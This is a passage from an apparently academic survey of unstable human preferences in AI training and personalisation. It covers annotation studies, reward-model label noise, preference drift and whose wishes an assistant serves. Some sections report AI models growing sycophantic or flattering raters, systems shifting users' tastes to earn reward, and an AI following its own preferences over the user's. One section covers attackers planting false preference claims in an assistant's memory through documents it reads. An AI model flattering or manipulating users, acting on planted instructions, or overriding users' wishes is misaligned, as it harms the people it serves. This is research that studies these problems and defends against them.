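| Non-attitude: she has no preference but answers anyway | A polite reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 | Discard it or give it little weight |
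| Constructed preference: she forms a view from whatever stands out | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact: she misunderstands the task or isn't paying attention | A reply that only repeats the prompt | 47, 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference, which may not have settled yet | A reply agreeing that leaders of insurrections are not good people | 63, 85 | Use it for training |

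Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which someone rated the same answer twice and gave scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine preference. These proportions don't show how common each kind is, because the researchers selected the cases for being inconsistent. The classification also depended on whether the researchers could think of a reason to care about the answer. They classified all 18 inconsistent ratings of greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, largely because of how they had defined that category.

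The ratings may also vary for reasons that would not affect training. PRISM participants rated up to four answers to the same opening prompt together, so a plain greeting could look better next to worse ones. Suppose someone rates A at 90 and B at 60 on Monday, then A at 70 and B at 40 on Tuesday. Both scores fell by 20 points, but a developer who turns them into comparisons gets "A over B" both times.

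Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the typical PRISM annotator gave conflicting scores to 55 percent of the similar pairs she rated. This probably overstates how inconsistent annotators are. The figure comes from a pool of about 44,000 pairs, selected by how similar the prompts were. PRISM contains roughly 40,000 pairs of different answers to the same opening prompt, so the pool may consist mostly of those, and people should rate different answers differently. Among 683 closely matched pairs, the figure was 20 percent.

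In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot are, from 0 to 100. Three pairs of requests seemed to ask for the same thing in different words. An annotator's two scores for a pair were within 15 points of each other 71 percent of the time and more than 30 points apart 17 percent of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

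Large differences were about equally common for the reactor pair (24 percent) and the pair about finding weaknesses in software (22 percent). But the average score differed by 15 points between the two reactor requests and by only 1 point between the two software requests. The reactor wording therefore seems to have shifted scores in one direction, as theories of construction predict, while the software scores shifted in both directions and could reflect noise. However, a single researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and an annotator might reasonably think that ignoring alarms is worse.

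Ghafouri and colleagues added a survey in which 15 people rated two pairs of requests, each pair wording the same request differently. Ratings differed significantly for one pair, and two participants (about 13 percent) changed a score by 15 points or more. The survey is too small to estimate how common such effects are.

A preference that an annotator constructs on the spot can still be useful for training if the chatbot's users would construct the same one. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if someone chooses A over B in 75 percent of contexts, developers can reasonably train on this as a weak preference. They object to training on reactions to wording or to the order of the responses. An annotator who is paid to compare two answers may notice different things from a user who needs help and sees only one answer.

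### Removing the inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues claim that filtering out inconsistent annotators reverses the majority's verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts in PluriHarms. To measure inconsistency, they grouped the prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm. For each person, they divided the variation in ratings within a theme by the variation in equally large random sets of that person's ratings. Then they repeatedly drew five annotators, either from the whole group or from only the more consistent half, and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the five rated it above 50.

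This measure uses no repeated questions. Someone who rates every request about privacy as harmful counts as consistent, while someone who rates a question about school records differently from an attempt to stalk a person counts as less consistent. Yet the second person may have thought harder about each request and might give the same ratings again next week.

The more consistent half of annotators also rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, and the correlation between annotators' inconsistency and their average harm rating was −0.65. The filter therefore removes mostly lenient annotators, which could reverse many verdicts even if everyone's opinions were stable. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the pattern as evidence that unstable judgements are biased towards leniency, and they leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. The pattern could equally reflect a disagreement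 about what counts as harmful, in which case the filter mostly excludes the ratings of one side.

Repeating some items would help to distinguish these explanations. Ghafouri and colleagues calculate that repeating 5 percent of the items in a project of 10,000 judgements would raise its cost from $5,000 to $5,250.

### Defending the wrong response

Wu tested annotators with a version of the trick in which people defend a photograph they didn't choose. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI responses from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human judgements. After some of the choices, participants saw a new page with one response under a heading that said they had selected it, and were asked to explain why it was better. In four of the 20 comparisons, the response shown was the one they had rejected.

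Participants missed 91 percent of the swaps, objecting to only 18 of 200, and 39 of the 50 participants never objected. One participant had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus. When the participant was shown the other answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet, they praised it as specific and accurate.

Wu takes this as evidence that the preferences behind AI training are constructed. But as with the photographs, people can miss a swap even if they had a preference. Many pairs may have been nearly tied, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Participants may also have trusted the page, which didn't show the other response, so they couldn't check.

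Some participants apparently noticed the swap, or at least remembered their choice, without objecting. Language models sorted the explanations by which response they described, with some checks by hand:

| Explanation after a swap | Share |
|---|---|
| Objected that this was not the chosen response | 9% |
| Gave reasons that fit the response originally chosen | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fit the swapped response | 21% |
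| Too vague to match to either | 35.5% |

Some trace of the original choice appeared in 43.5 percent of the explanations, about twice the share that clearly adopted the wrong response. Two fifths of participants also showed some awareness of the swaps, either during the task or in a questionnaire afterwards. Wu replies that when people notice a swap without saying so, it makes no difference to developers, who record only the labels. This point would matter if annotation platforms swapped people's choices. In ordinary annotation, the developer has the original click, and a person's failure to notice a later swap doesn't make that click wrong.

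Wu's experiments with AI judges suggest that detecting a swap depends partly on having a record of the choice. Fifteen language models chose between responses, and Wu then calmly told each model that it had chosen the other one. Nine of the models accepted the false claim at most 1.5 percent of the time when their earlier choice and reasons were still in the conversation. One of those nine, DeepSeek-R1, accepted it 52 percent of the time when the conversation contained its choice but not its reasons.

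A more direct test of annotators' preferences would be to show people the same pairs again, without a swap, and see whether they choose the same responses. Wu lists this as future work.

### How many wrong labels a reward model can absorb

The usual test of a reward model is how often it gives the higher score to the response people chose. A developer who relies on this test may not notice that some labels are arbitrary. Wu trained reward models on about 160,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF after randomly swapping some of the labels. The table compares the smaller of two models with the same model trained on the original labels.

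| Labels swapped | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Test pairs ranked the other way |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 | 44% |

The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses shrank much faster. For the smaller model, it halved when Wu had swapped 16 percent of the labels, and for a model with 2 billion parameters, it halved at 33 percent.

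The difference comes from the loss function. Suppose annotators choose A over B 90 percent of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of ln 9, or 2.20. If a developer swaps a fifth of the labels at random, A's share falls to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74 percent, and the gap falls to 1.05. A still scores higher, so accuracy on this pair doesn't change. Random errors shrink the gap but reverse it only if they affect more than half the labels. Errors that mostly favour one kind of answer, such as longer ones, can reverse it with far fewer wrong labels.

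Wu also found that swapping every label on the 30 percent of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly eliminated the signal, while swapping the 30 percent with the largest gaps did much less damage. People are least sure about close pairs, so their errors may fall where they do the most harm. But an annotator who guesses on a close pair is wrong only about half the time, whereas Wu reversed every label, so guessing should do less harm than this experiment suggests.

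Wu tested how bad labels affect a chatbot's answers by generating 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. Each damaged reward model selected the best response, and the undamaged model scored the selections. When half the training labels had been swapped, the selected responses scored no better than ones picked at random. The damaged model's own scores for its selections still rose with the number of responses, because the highest score in a larger set tends to be higher. But the undamaged model was trained on labels from the same annotators, so a high score from it doesn't prove that users would like the answer.

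### What people ask for and what they reward

Researchers can also use PRISM to compare stated and revealed preferences. Before talking to any chatbot, participants rated how much they cared about seven qualities, including factual accuracy, safety and creativity. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) compared these priorities with the ratings 1,396 of the participants later gave to 29,347 answers from 21 models.

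Length, which the survey hadn't mentioned, was the feature most strongly associated with high ratings. Among answers to the same prompt, an answer one standard deviation longer was rated 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale, after accounting for other features and for which model wrote it. Answers with refusals or disclaimers about being an AI tended to get lower ratings. Cautious phrases made almost no difference, although participants had rated safety as important.

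Whether people's ratings matched their priorities depended on how Chen and colleagues measured the qualities. They first used features of the text, such as the number of numerals and capitalised words for factual accuracy. People who cared more about a quality did not reliably give higher ratings to answers with more of the matching feature. The researchers also measured each model's qualities by how other participants had judged it. On this measure, people did favour models that were strong on the qualities they cared about. The effect was small, averaging about 0.9 points for a one-standard-deviation difference in priority. It disappeared when the researchers deliberately mismatched priorities and qualities, so a general liking for good models does not fully explain it.

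Someone who says she values accuracy but doesn't reward answers full of names and numbers may have a different idea of accuracy from the researchers, so the mismatch is weaker evidence that her preferences are constructed. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones, which suggests that some of them had a lasting preference about length.

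Knowing about a person still hardly helped to predict her choices. Chen and colleagues built a pooled model that used the same weights for everyone, and it correctly ordered 65.8 percent of pairs of answers it had not seen. They then added various kinds of personal information:

| Change to the pooled model | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Feedback from the person's other conversations | +0.13 |
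| Weights learned from her other ratings | −0.02 |
| Her stated priorities, applied to text features | −0.23 |
| Her demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| A more flexible pooled model, with no personal information | +1.11 |

No kind of personal information tested added more than 0.13 points, while a better description of what people in general like added more than eight times as much.

### The same people two years later

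*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested personalisation by asking the original PRISM participants to judge it. In September 2025, nearly two years after PRISM, 530 of them returned for blind conversations with four chatbots. One was an ordinary Llama model. The researchers had tuned the second on everyone's pooled PRISM ratings, using a method that makes preferred answers more likely without a separate reward model. The third had the same kind of tuning but also learned a code for each person, which works like ten extra words before that person's prompt. The fourth received a written description of the person instead.

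| Model | Share of trials in which people preferred its first answer | Rating after the conversation, compared with ordinary Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned to the individual | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Tuned on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Ordinary Llama | 22.0% | 0 |
| Given a description | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Pooled tuning achieved about three quarters of the improvement in ratings. Individual tuning added 1.5 points out of 100, which was barely statistically significant. The difference between the two tuned models was not significant, after correction for multiple tests, when people picked their favourite first answer or ranked the chatbots after talking to them. The poor result for written descriptions may not apply to stronger chatbots, because Kirk and colleagues used small models and simple prompts.

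Length again explains part of the result. The tuned models wrote longer answers, and each extra 100 characters in a first answer multiplied its odds of being the favourite by about 1.6. Accounting for length removed much of pooled tuning's advantage over ordinary Llama, but the individually tuned model kept a significant advantage. It may have learned something about individuals besides how long they like answers to be.

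The tuned models also scored higher for sycophancy, meaning flattery and too-ready agreement, when another language model scored the conversations. Participants rated chatbots higher when they were more sycophantic, even after Kirk and colleagues accounted for length. These ratings may reflect real preferences for how a conversation feels at the time, but they don't show that anyone would ask for flattery when describing an ideal assistant.

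Participants had written such descriptions in 2023, as instructions for how an AI should behave. An appendix to the study reports that when they saw their descriptions again, 488 of the 530, or 92 percent, agreed that their old answer still represented their preferences. Over the same period, the share who used chatbots daily had risen from 5 to 32 percent, so their views apparently changed little even as many of them gained experience with chatbots.

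But Kirk and colleagues showed people their old instructions before asking whether they still agreed, and Wu's participants tended to accept what a page presented as their own choice. Many of the instructions in Kirk's study also asked for things few people would reject, such as honesty. When Kirk and colleagues invited participants to edit the text until it matched their current views, 47 percent changed something, though some only corrected the wording. A better test would have participants write new instructions before seeing the old ones.

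### Why personal data adds so little

Unstable preferences could explain why individual tuning barely beats pooled tuning, but so could shared preferences or a shortage of data about each person.

There is some evidence that these preferences are unstable. Chen and colleagues found that the weight given to most features varied at least as much between one person's conversations as between people. Kirk and colleagues asked participants to rate and rank the same four chatbots at the end of each trial, and the two methods agreed on the favourite only 69 percent of the time. Guessing would give 25 percent, so the answers were far from random, but no personalised system could have matched both methods when they disagreed.

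However, some of the variation between conversations is easy to explain, since people gave length more weight when they had written a long prompt or were discussing something controversial. A person can have a stable preference for short answers to simple questions and long answers to hard ones, and a system that learns a single weight for length will treat the resulting variation as noise.

Shared preferences help explain why pooled tuning works so well. Most people seem to like answers that are relevant, coherent and fairly long, and a model can learn this from anyone's feedback. Kirk and colleagues add that pooled tuning may already adapt somewhat to individuals, because people with similar tastes may write similar prompts. But Chen and colleagues estimated that people have lasting differences in the weight they give to length, with a mean of 0.23 and a standard deviation of 0.17. If these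 weights follow a bell curve, about one person in eleven prefers shorter answers when everything else is equal.

A shortage of data is the best-supported explanation. Participants had a median of six conversations each. When Chen and colleagues estimated each person's weights separately from two halves of their conversations, the estimates had a correlation of only about 0.02. They then simulated people who had equally few conversations but whose weights had a stable part as large as the one they had estimated. The simulated correlations were just as low, between 0.01 and 0.04, so the low correlation among real participants doesn't prove that people have no stable preferences.

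For length, the simulated correlation was 0.044. The standard formula for how reliability increases as a test gets longer implies that a system would need about 65 conversations with each person before stable differences between people accounted for half of the variation in its estimates. Many regular chatbot users must have had that many conversations, but the PRISM participants had fewer. Within PRISM, accuracy did not clearly improve as people had a few more conversations, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out an improvement.

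A shortage of data therefore explains the failure to learn individual weights without assuming that preferences are unstable. Neither PRISM study shows that they are stable, however, because neither deliberately repeated pairs of answers, whereas the kidney study did repeat pairs of patients. If people often contradicted themselves on repeated pairs, more data of the same kind wouldn't help much. If they repeated their choices but disagreed with one another, longer records of each person's choices should make individual tuning more useful. If they repeated their choices and mostly agreed with one another, pooled tuning would already give them most of what they want.

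## Personalising AI to users whose preferences change

An AI assistant that works with the same person for months has to infer her preferences from her choices. It should average out random variation in those choices, learn which contexts change what she wants, and revise its estimate when her preferences shift. But the assistant can cause some of these shifts itself by recommending, explaining and flattering. If developers train it to please users, it may do so by changing their preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy.

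### How much weight the latest session deserves

Suppose an assistant is learning how long a user likes its answers to be. Each session gives it one reading of her preferred length, which random error typically throws off by 50 words. Between sessions, the preference itself drifts a little in one direction or the other. The assistant can follow it by correcting its old estimate by a fraction K of the difference:

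new estimate = old estimate + K × (latest reading − old estimate)

If we measure length in hundreds of words, the error in a reading has a variance r of 0.25. Let q be the variance of the drift between sessions. Engineers call the best rule of this kind a Kalman filter, and in the long run its weight settles at

K = P / (P + r), where P = [q + √(q² + 4qr)] / 2.

P is the variance of the assistant's error about her current preference just before a new reading. If her preference typically moves by 10 words between sessions, q is 0.01 and the newest session should get 18 percent of the weight, rising to 62 percent if it typically moves by 50 words, where q is 0.25. The table gives the typical error of the assistant's estimate, in words, for each combination.

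| Typical drift between sessions | Newest session gets 18% | Newest session gets 62% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 words | 21 | 34 |
| 50 words | 73 | 39 |

An assistant that treats noise as change is off by 34 words, when it could have been off by 21. Treating change as noise is the worse mistake here. When a user's preference moves quickly, an assistant that does this is off by 73 words, when it could have been off by about 50 by ignoring her earlier readings and using only the latest one.

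To choose K, the assistant has to know q and r separately, and it can't learn them just by comparing each session with the next. The difference between two consecutive readings has a variance of q + 2r, which is 0.51 both when q is 0.01 and r is 0.25 and when q is 0.25 and r is 0.13. In the second case, the newest session deserves 73 percent of the weight. Asking the same thing twice within a session distinguishes the cases, because her preference has no time to drift. The variance of the difference is then 2r, or 0.50 in the first case and 0.26 in the second. Comparing sessions further apart can also work, but it takes a long record and assumes the drift is steady.

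An assistant that repeats questions within a session has to disguise the repeats. These repeats also miss moods that last the whole session, which can look like drift in preferences from one session to the next. The kidney study repeated questions both within and between sessions, but people talking to a chatbot seldom ask for the same thing twice.

If a user wants 100 words on her phone and 500 at her desk, the assistant should keep a separate estimate for each. *Fleet Pilot* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) goes further and uses no fixed profile of the user. Its method retrieves the past exchanges most relevant to the current request and uses them to adjust the language model's internal activations. They report that it beats other methods, especially when users have little history or their interests change quickly. But dividing a user's record by context leaves less evidence for each context,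 and PRISM-X gained little from individual tuning even with the record undivided.

### What a life event reveals

A user may tell an assistant about her new job without saying that she now wants different answers. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) studied how often such events change preferences and whether language models can work out the change.

One study followed 160 people through seven surveys over 13 weeks. In each survey, participants described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks, chose six of their preferences that it might affect, and rated them on a seven-point scale. Two weeks later they rated the same six again. Among 470 experiences that had taken place or were under way, 17.5 percent were followed by a change of at least three points in two to five of the six ratings. With a threshold of two points, the figure was 46 percent.

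Li and colleagues interpret the 17.5 percent as the share of events that change preferences, but they left delayed and cancelled events out of the calculation and report no comparison with people whose plans fell through. Noise could therefore account for much of the figure. If each rating independently had a 13 percent chance of moving three points at random, about 18 percent of events would meet the criterion. Random errors of a little over one point per rating would be enough to produce this. The released data include events that didn't happen, so other researchers could make the missing comparison. Participants had also picked the preferences they expected to change, so the rate for preferences in general is probably lower.

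For the benchmark, language models generated six months of conversations for 360 imaginary users. In one history, a restaurant owner going through a breakup wants to be comforted with stories. After later events, including a fire at her restaurant, she comes to prefer step-by-step plans. The night before a radio debate, she asks for a "confidence jolt", and the model being tested has to pick which of five replies suits her. When a preference has changed, one of the wrong replies fits the old preference.

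The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8 percent of the 4,245 questions correctly. The average was 26 percent, little better than the 20 percent expected from guessing, partly because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models got wrong without the history. Models chose the outdated reply in 29 percent of their wrong answers, compared with the 25 percent expected if errors were spread evenly. All 25 models showed this modest bias. Average accuracy was 25 percent for changed preferences and 28 percent for unchanged ones, so most of the difficulty did not come from preferences changing.

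Li and colleagues also tested two newer models on 200 questions about changed preferences. GPT-6 Astra got 28.5 percent right and Gemini 4 Argon 63.5 percent. Neither did better when given only the relevant conversations, so the length of the history wasn't the obstacle. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the new preference raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 22 percentage points and Gemini 4 Argon's by 11. Memory systems that search for passages resembling the current question did not help any of the older models tested. One common search method found the conversation about the life event less often than a random draw would have, because a conversation about a fire, for example, contains nothing about how the user likes advice.

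People can usually infer the new preference. When three annotators saw the old preference and the conversation about the event, a majority chose the intended answer for 87 percent of 60 questions. But a language model invented the event and its effect, so the annotators were judging what would be plausible for a fictional character. Even if none of the large changes in the human study were noise, they followed only about one event in six, whereas 59 percent of the benchmark's questions involve a changed preference. A model that scored well by assuming that life events change preferences would often be wrong about real users. When a user mentions a promotion, it is safer to raise q for a while, so that her next few sessions count for more, or to ask her whether her preferences have changed.

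### A change of mind or a planted instruction

An assistant that readily updates its record of a user's preferences is also easier to deceive. Suppose its memory records that an engineer wants detailed technical explanations, and it later reads a sentence saying she now wants short summaries without code. She may have moved into management, want brevity only for meetings, or be joking after a long answer. An attacker may also have planted the sentence in a document the assistant read. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) tries to tell these cases apart.

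Simple defences look at how recently the user confirmed the old preference and where the new claim came from. Hossain and colleagues prove that against the worst attacker, every rule using only these two clues satisfies

share of planted claims accepted + share of genuine changes rejected ≥ 1 − δ,

where δ, between 0 and 1, measures how different planted claims must look from genuine ones in timing and source. If δ is 0.2, an assistant that rejects only 10 percent of genuine changes must accept at least 70 percent of planted claims.

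The CAPTURE system uses the whole history and chooses among six responses to a new claim. It can keep the old belief, add a new one, limit the old one to a context, replace it, set the claim aside until more evidence arrives, or ask the user. Its memory holds lasting preferences, preferences tied to a project or setting, and goals for the current session. Its confidence in each kind fades at a different speed. At the basic rates, after a week without confirmation it keeps 93 percent of its confidence in a lasting preference, 50 percent in a contextual one and 3 percent in a session goal.

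Hossain and colleagues compared CAPTURE with other methods on 480 simulated interactions. One of these methods learned from the same labelled examples as CAPTURE but had a simpler memory.

| Method | Genuine changes followed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the most recent information | 85.7% | 51.6% |
| Trust only the user's own messages | 74.1% | 20.0% |
| Same training, simpler memory | 82.1% | 15.9% |
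| CAPTURE | 83.5% | 11.5% |

Most of the improvement over the simple rules came from the training examples. CAPTURE mainly outperforms the rule that trusts only the user's own messages when the user pastes a passage that an attacker wrote, because the attacker's claim then seems to come from the user. But when attackers tailored their wording to CAPTURE, their success rate rose to 24.7 percent, about the same as against that rule.

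When a user's preferences changed with the setting, CAPTURE correctly limited the old belief to the setting where it applied 71 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for a system that replaces any contradicted belief. On HorizonBench, which contains no attacks, CAPTURE revised beliefs no more accurately than a system that favours recent information, but it was better at resolving contradictions (0.72 against 0.58). Suspicion of new claims helps mainly when someone may be planting them. Even a perfect detector of planted text would not flag a sincere change of taste that the assistant's own recommendations had caused.

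### When changing the user pays

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models people whose preferences change. It scores an AI agent's actions with a reward function R_θ that depends on θ, the person's "cognitive state", which includes her preferences, beliefs and moods. The agent's actions can change θ, and the same action may get different scores in different states. The usual mathematical model of an AI agent has one fixed reward function.

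Suppose a service can show a user either essays or short clips for ten days. Essays are worth 0.6 a day to her and don't affect her taste. Clips are worth 0.3 a day at first, but after two days her taste shifts and they are worth 0.9 a day. If we score each day by her taste on that day, clips total 2 × 0.3 + 8 × 0.9 = 7.8, more than the 6.0 for essays. If we score every day by her original taste, clips total only 3.0, and essays still total 6.0.

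Recommender systems that learn from clicks roughly follow the first way of scoring, because each click reflects the user's taste at that moment. The shift in taste can happen without anyone intending it, because a system that tries both options for long enough learns that clips bring more reward. Clips overtake essays only after the fourth day, so a service that planned three days ahead would choose essays. But short planning periods don't prevent all harmful influence. A system that ignores the future is still rewarded for clickbait, which earns a click today but reduces trust later.

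Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards for what an AI should maximise. The table shows how each applies to the example, assuming the user's taste would not have changed without the clips.

| Whose taste counts | Choice in the example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hers at each moment | Clips, 7.8 to 6.0 | Rewards the system for changing her |
| Hers at the end | Clips, 9.0 to 6.0 | Ignores what she wanted earlier |
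| Hers at the start | Essays, 6.0 to 3.0 | Can lock in old tastes |
| The taste she would have had without the system | Essays | Gives up on helping her improve on that taste |
| Hers at each moment, with no influence allowed | Essays | May leave the system able to do very little |
| Hers today, with no planning ahead | Essays, 0.6 to 0.3 | Still rewards influence that pays at once |
| One the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer | The designer has to justify it |
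| Every taste she could come to have, each of which must find the system no worse than nothing | Either, if doing nothing is worth 0 | Where tastes conflict more sharply, may permit only doing nothing |

Serving her original taste can go wrong, because the result depends on when the developer measures that taste. If she already loves clips by then, the system will keep showing them even after she tires of them. Serving an original wish can also make someone miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet although he would hate the life. An assistant that maximised his original wish would push him into poetry and keep him there.

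They think standard RLHF resembles the second row, because annotators judge an answer after reading it. A model can then earn higher ratings by persuading or flattering them. This may partly explain why the tuned models in PRISM-X are sycophantic, although people may simply enjoy flattery without it changing what they want.

The examples are invented and assume that the system knows how people's tastes respond, so they show that such incentives can exist but not how often they matter. Evidence from real platforms is less specific. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites a randomised experiment before the 2018 American elections, in which people who deactivated Facebook followed the news less, became less polarised and reported greater well-being. Facebook evidently influenced them, but the experiment can't show that its algorithms had learned to change users' tastes because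 they had an incentive to do so.

We can't tell from the numbers alone whether an influence is bad, either. If the clips were Bach recordings, the user would be like Stigler and Becker's listener, who gets little from the first recordings and a great deal from later ones. The scores would still be 7.8 and 3.0, but she might be grateful to the service for persisting. Carroll and colleagues likewise point out that a different story about the same numbers can make an influence seem desirable.

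### Proposals for whose wishes to serve

Developers could have an assistant follow the preferences a user's behaviour reveals. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) accepts that an AI can obtain the data this requires, but objects that people sometimes prefer things that harm them, and that their behaviour is informative only about choices they actually face. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) compares the alternatives to two kinds of political representative, a delegate who does what voters ask and a trustee who does what he judges to be in their interest.

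Carroll and colleagues describe a case that is hard for an assistant acting as either a delegate or a trustee. Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget those instructions and order fast food. A delegate now has two conflicting instructions, while a trustee might hold her to the first even though she may have had a good reason to change her mind.

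Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan propose modelling users as having an impulsive side and a reflective one. If impulse keeps people scrolling, more time on a platform can mean less satisfaction. A service could therefore give more weight to what a user saves for later than to what she clicks at midnight. This would help Alice if her second request was an impulse. But behavioural welfare economics has no agreed way to decide which choices to discount. The reflective side may also shift. In the example with clips, the user might, after ten days, calmly ask for clips a week in advance.

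Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject the assumption that alignment means satisfying preferences. They argue that an AI should meet standards suited to its social role, negotiated by the people it affects. We already judge influence partly by role. We expect a teacher to give pupils a taste for long novels, but we would object if a pharmacist gave customers a taste for painkillers. Judging by role handles the comparison between Bach and clips better than any single formula. But people haven't agreed what the role of a general assistant is, and even a good role doesn't settle how to act when a user's wishes change. A dietitian, for example, might reasonably keep Alice to her plan or help her revise it.

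Kanwal and Tran would let an AI pursue a person's well-being only within limits on how it changes her. They propose five: it should not set her impulses against her deeper commitments, she should endorse the outcome afterwards, its influence should be bounded, it should not make her factual beliefs less accurate, and it should keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants.

Kanwal and Tran limit influence by comparing her expected preferences with those she would have under some baseline and adding up the differences over time. In the example, her valuation of clips is 0.6 above the baseline on each of the last eight days, for a total of 4.8. A limit of 3 would forbid showing clips for all ten days, but it would also forbid the Bach recordings. They also want to limit how fast preferences change, but their formula limits the difference from the baseline on each day, so a gradual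 change of the same size would exceed the limit too. Requiring her to endorse the outcome could instead allow too much, because they judge endorsement by her final preferences, and by then she may be delighted with the clips.

Experiments can partly establish the baseline. A developer could randomly leave some users without personalised recommendations and ask both groups the same questions every month. Comparing their answers would show how much personalisation changes users' preferences on average. But Kanwal and Tran accept that it would be wrong to protect the baseline if it includes addiction or discrimination, and that someone has to decide which changes count as improvements.

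Asking users leaves more of that decision to them, but it is a limited way to find out what they want. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), people wrote instructions for an AI that would make risky choices on their behalf, and their payment depended on the result. An AI that saw 13 of a person's earlier choices predicted their choices better on average than one that read their instructions. The advantage varied between people and seemed largest for those whose choices departed most from expected utility theory.

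However, choices are a poor guide to whether someone welcomes a change in herself. An assistant could ask "You have been watching more clips lately. Is that what you want?" and offer to go back. This question isn't neutral, since asking people about their plans can change what they do, and Wu's participants seldom objected when a page misreported their choice. The assistant should at least avoid describing the new taste as hers before she answers. She must also be free to say yes, though she could then be approving a change that the assistant caused. Whether to accept that answer again depends on which influences one considers legitimate. This matters little for most requests, such as whether to use bullet points, but far more for an assistant that someone consults daily about her health or politics. Kanwal and Tran sensibly suggest that safeguards should grow with a system's influence.

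### When an AI chooses for someone

Some assistants now book, buy and schedule without waiting for approval, so their choices form a record that an analyst can test. Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, works out what such a record can establish. In the model, the AI follows the person's preferences with probability α and its own otherwise:

P(AI chooses x) = α × u(x) / (sum of u over the menu) + (1 − α) × v(x) / (sum of v over the menu)

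Here u gives the person's strengths and v the AI's, as in the Bradley-Terry model. Suleymanov calls α the AI's compliance and the similarity of u and v its alignment. An AI whose preferences are the opposite of the user's but that always obeys makes the same choices as one that shares her preferences. If compliance falls slightly, only the AI with opposite preferences will harm her.

In one of Suleymanov's examples, the person's strengths for options A, B, C and D are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4 : 5, the AI's are 5 : 4 : 2 : 1, and α is 3/4. When offered only A and B, the AI chooses A 39 percent of the time, so the odds of A against B are 7 to 11. When offered all four, it chooses A 17 percent of the time and B 21 percent, so the odds are 4 to 5. If the AI's choices came from a single set of strengths, the odds would not depend on the menu, so the change shows that they come from two.

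If the analyst also has the user's own choices, she can calculate α and then the AI's strengths. With only the AI's choices, she can generally recover both sets of strengths from as few as four options, but she can't tell which set belongs to the user. A user with strengths 5, 4, 2 and 1 whose AI follows her a quarter of the time would produce the same data. The analyst therefore learns how much the user and the AI disagree, but not whether the AI usually follows the user. She learns even less if the odds of choosing one option over another never change with the menu, because the AI could then be perfectly aligned, perfectly obedient or ignoring the user altogether.

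An AI can also choose badly because it is mistaken about the facts. *Choice via AI* (2026) models an AI that may misread which options are available, and works out when its recommendations still match the person's preferences. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) combines a model's stated beliefs with utilities estimated from its choices, to separate losses due to false beliefs from losses due to the wrong preferences. If an assistant books a noisy hotel, for example, the remedy depends on whether it misjudged how noisy the hotel was or how much the user would mind.

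Suleymanov's model also assumes that the person has one fixed set of strengths. Suppose instead that a user has strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 5 when she books travel for work and 5, 4, 2 and 1 when she books for her family, and that three quarters of her bookings are for work. An AI that always followed her preferences would produce the same record as in the example, but an analyst who assumed fixed preferences would conclude that it was acting against them either a quarter or three quarters of the time. To avoid this mistake, the analyst would need to record what each trip was for and have the user make some of the bookings herself.
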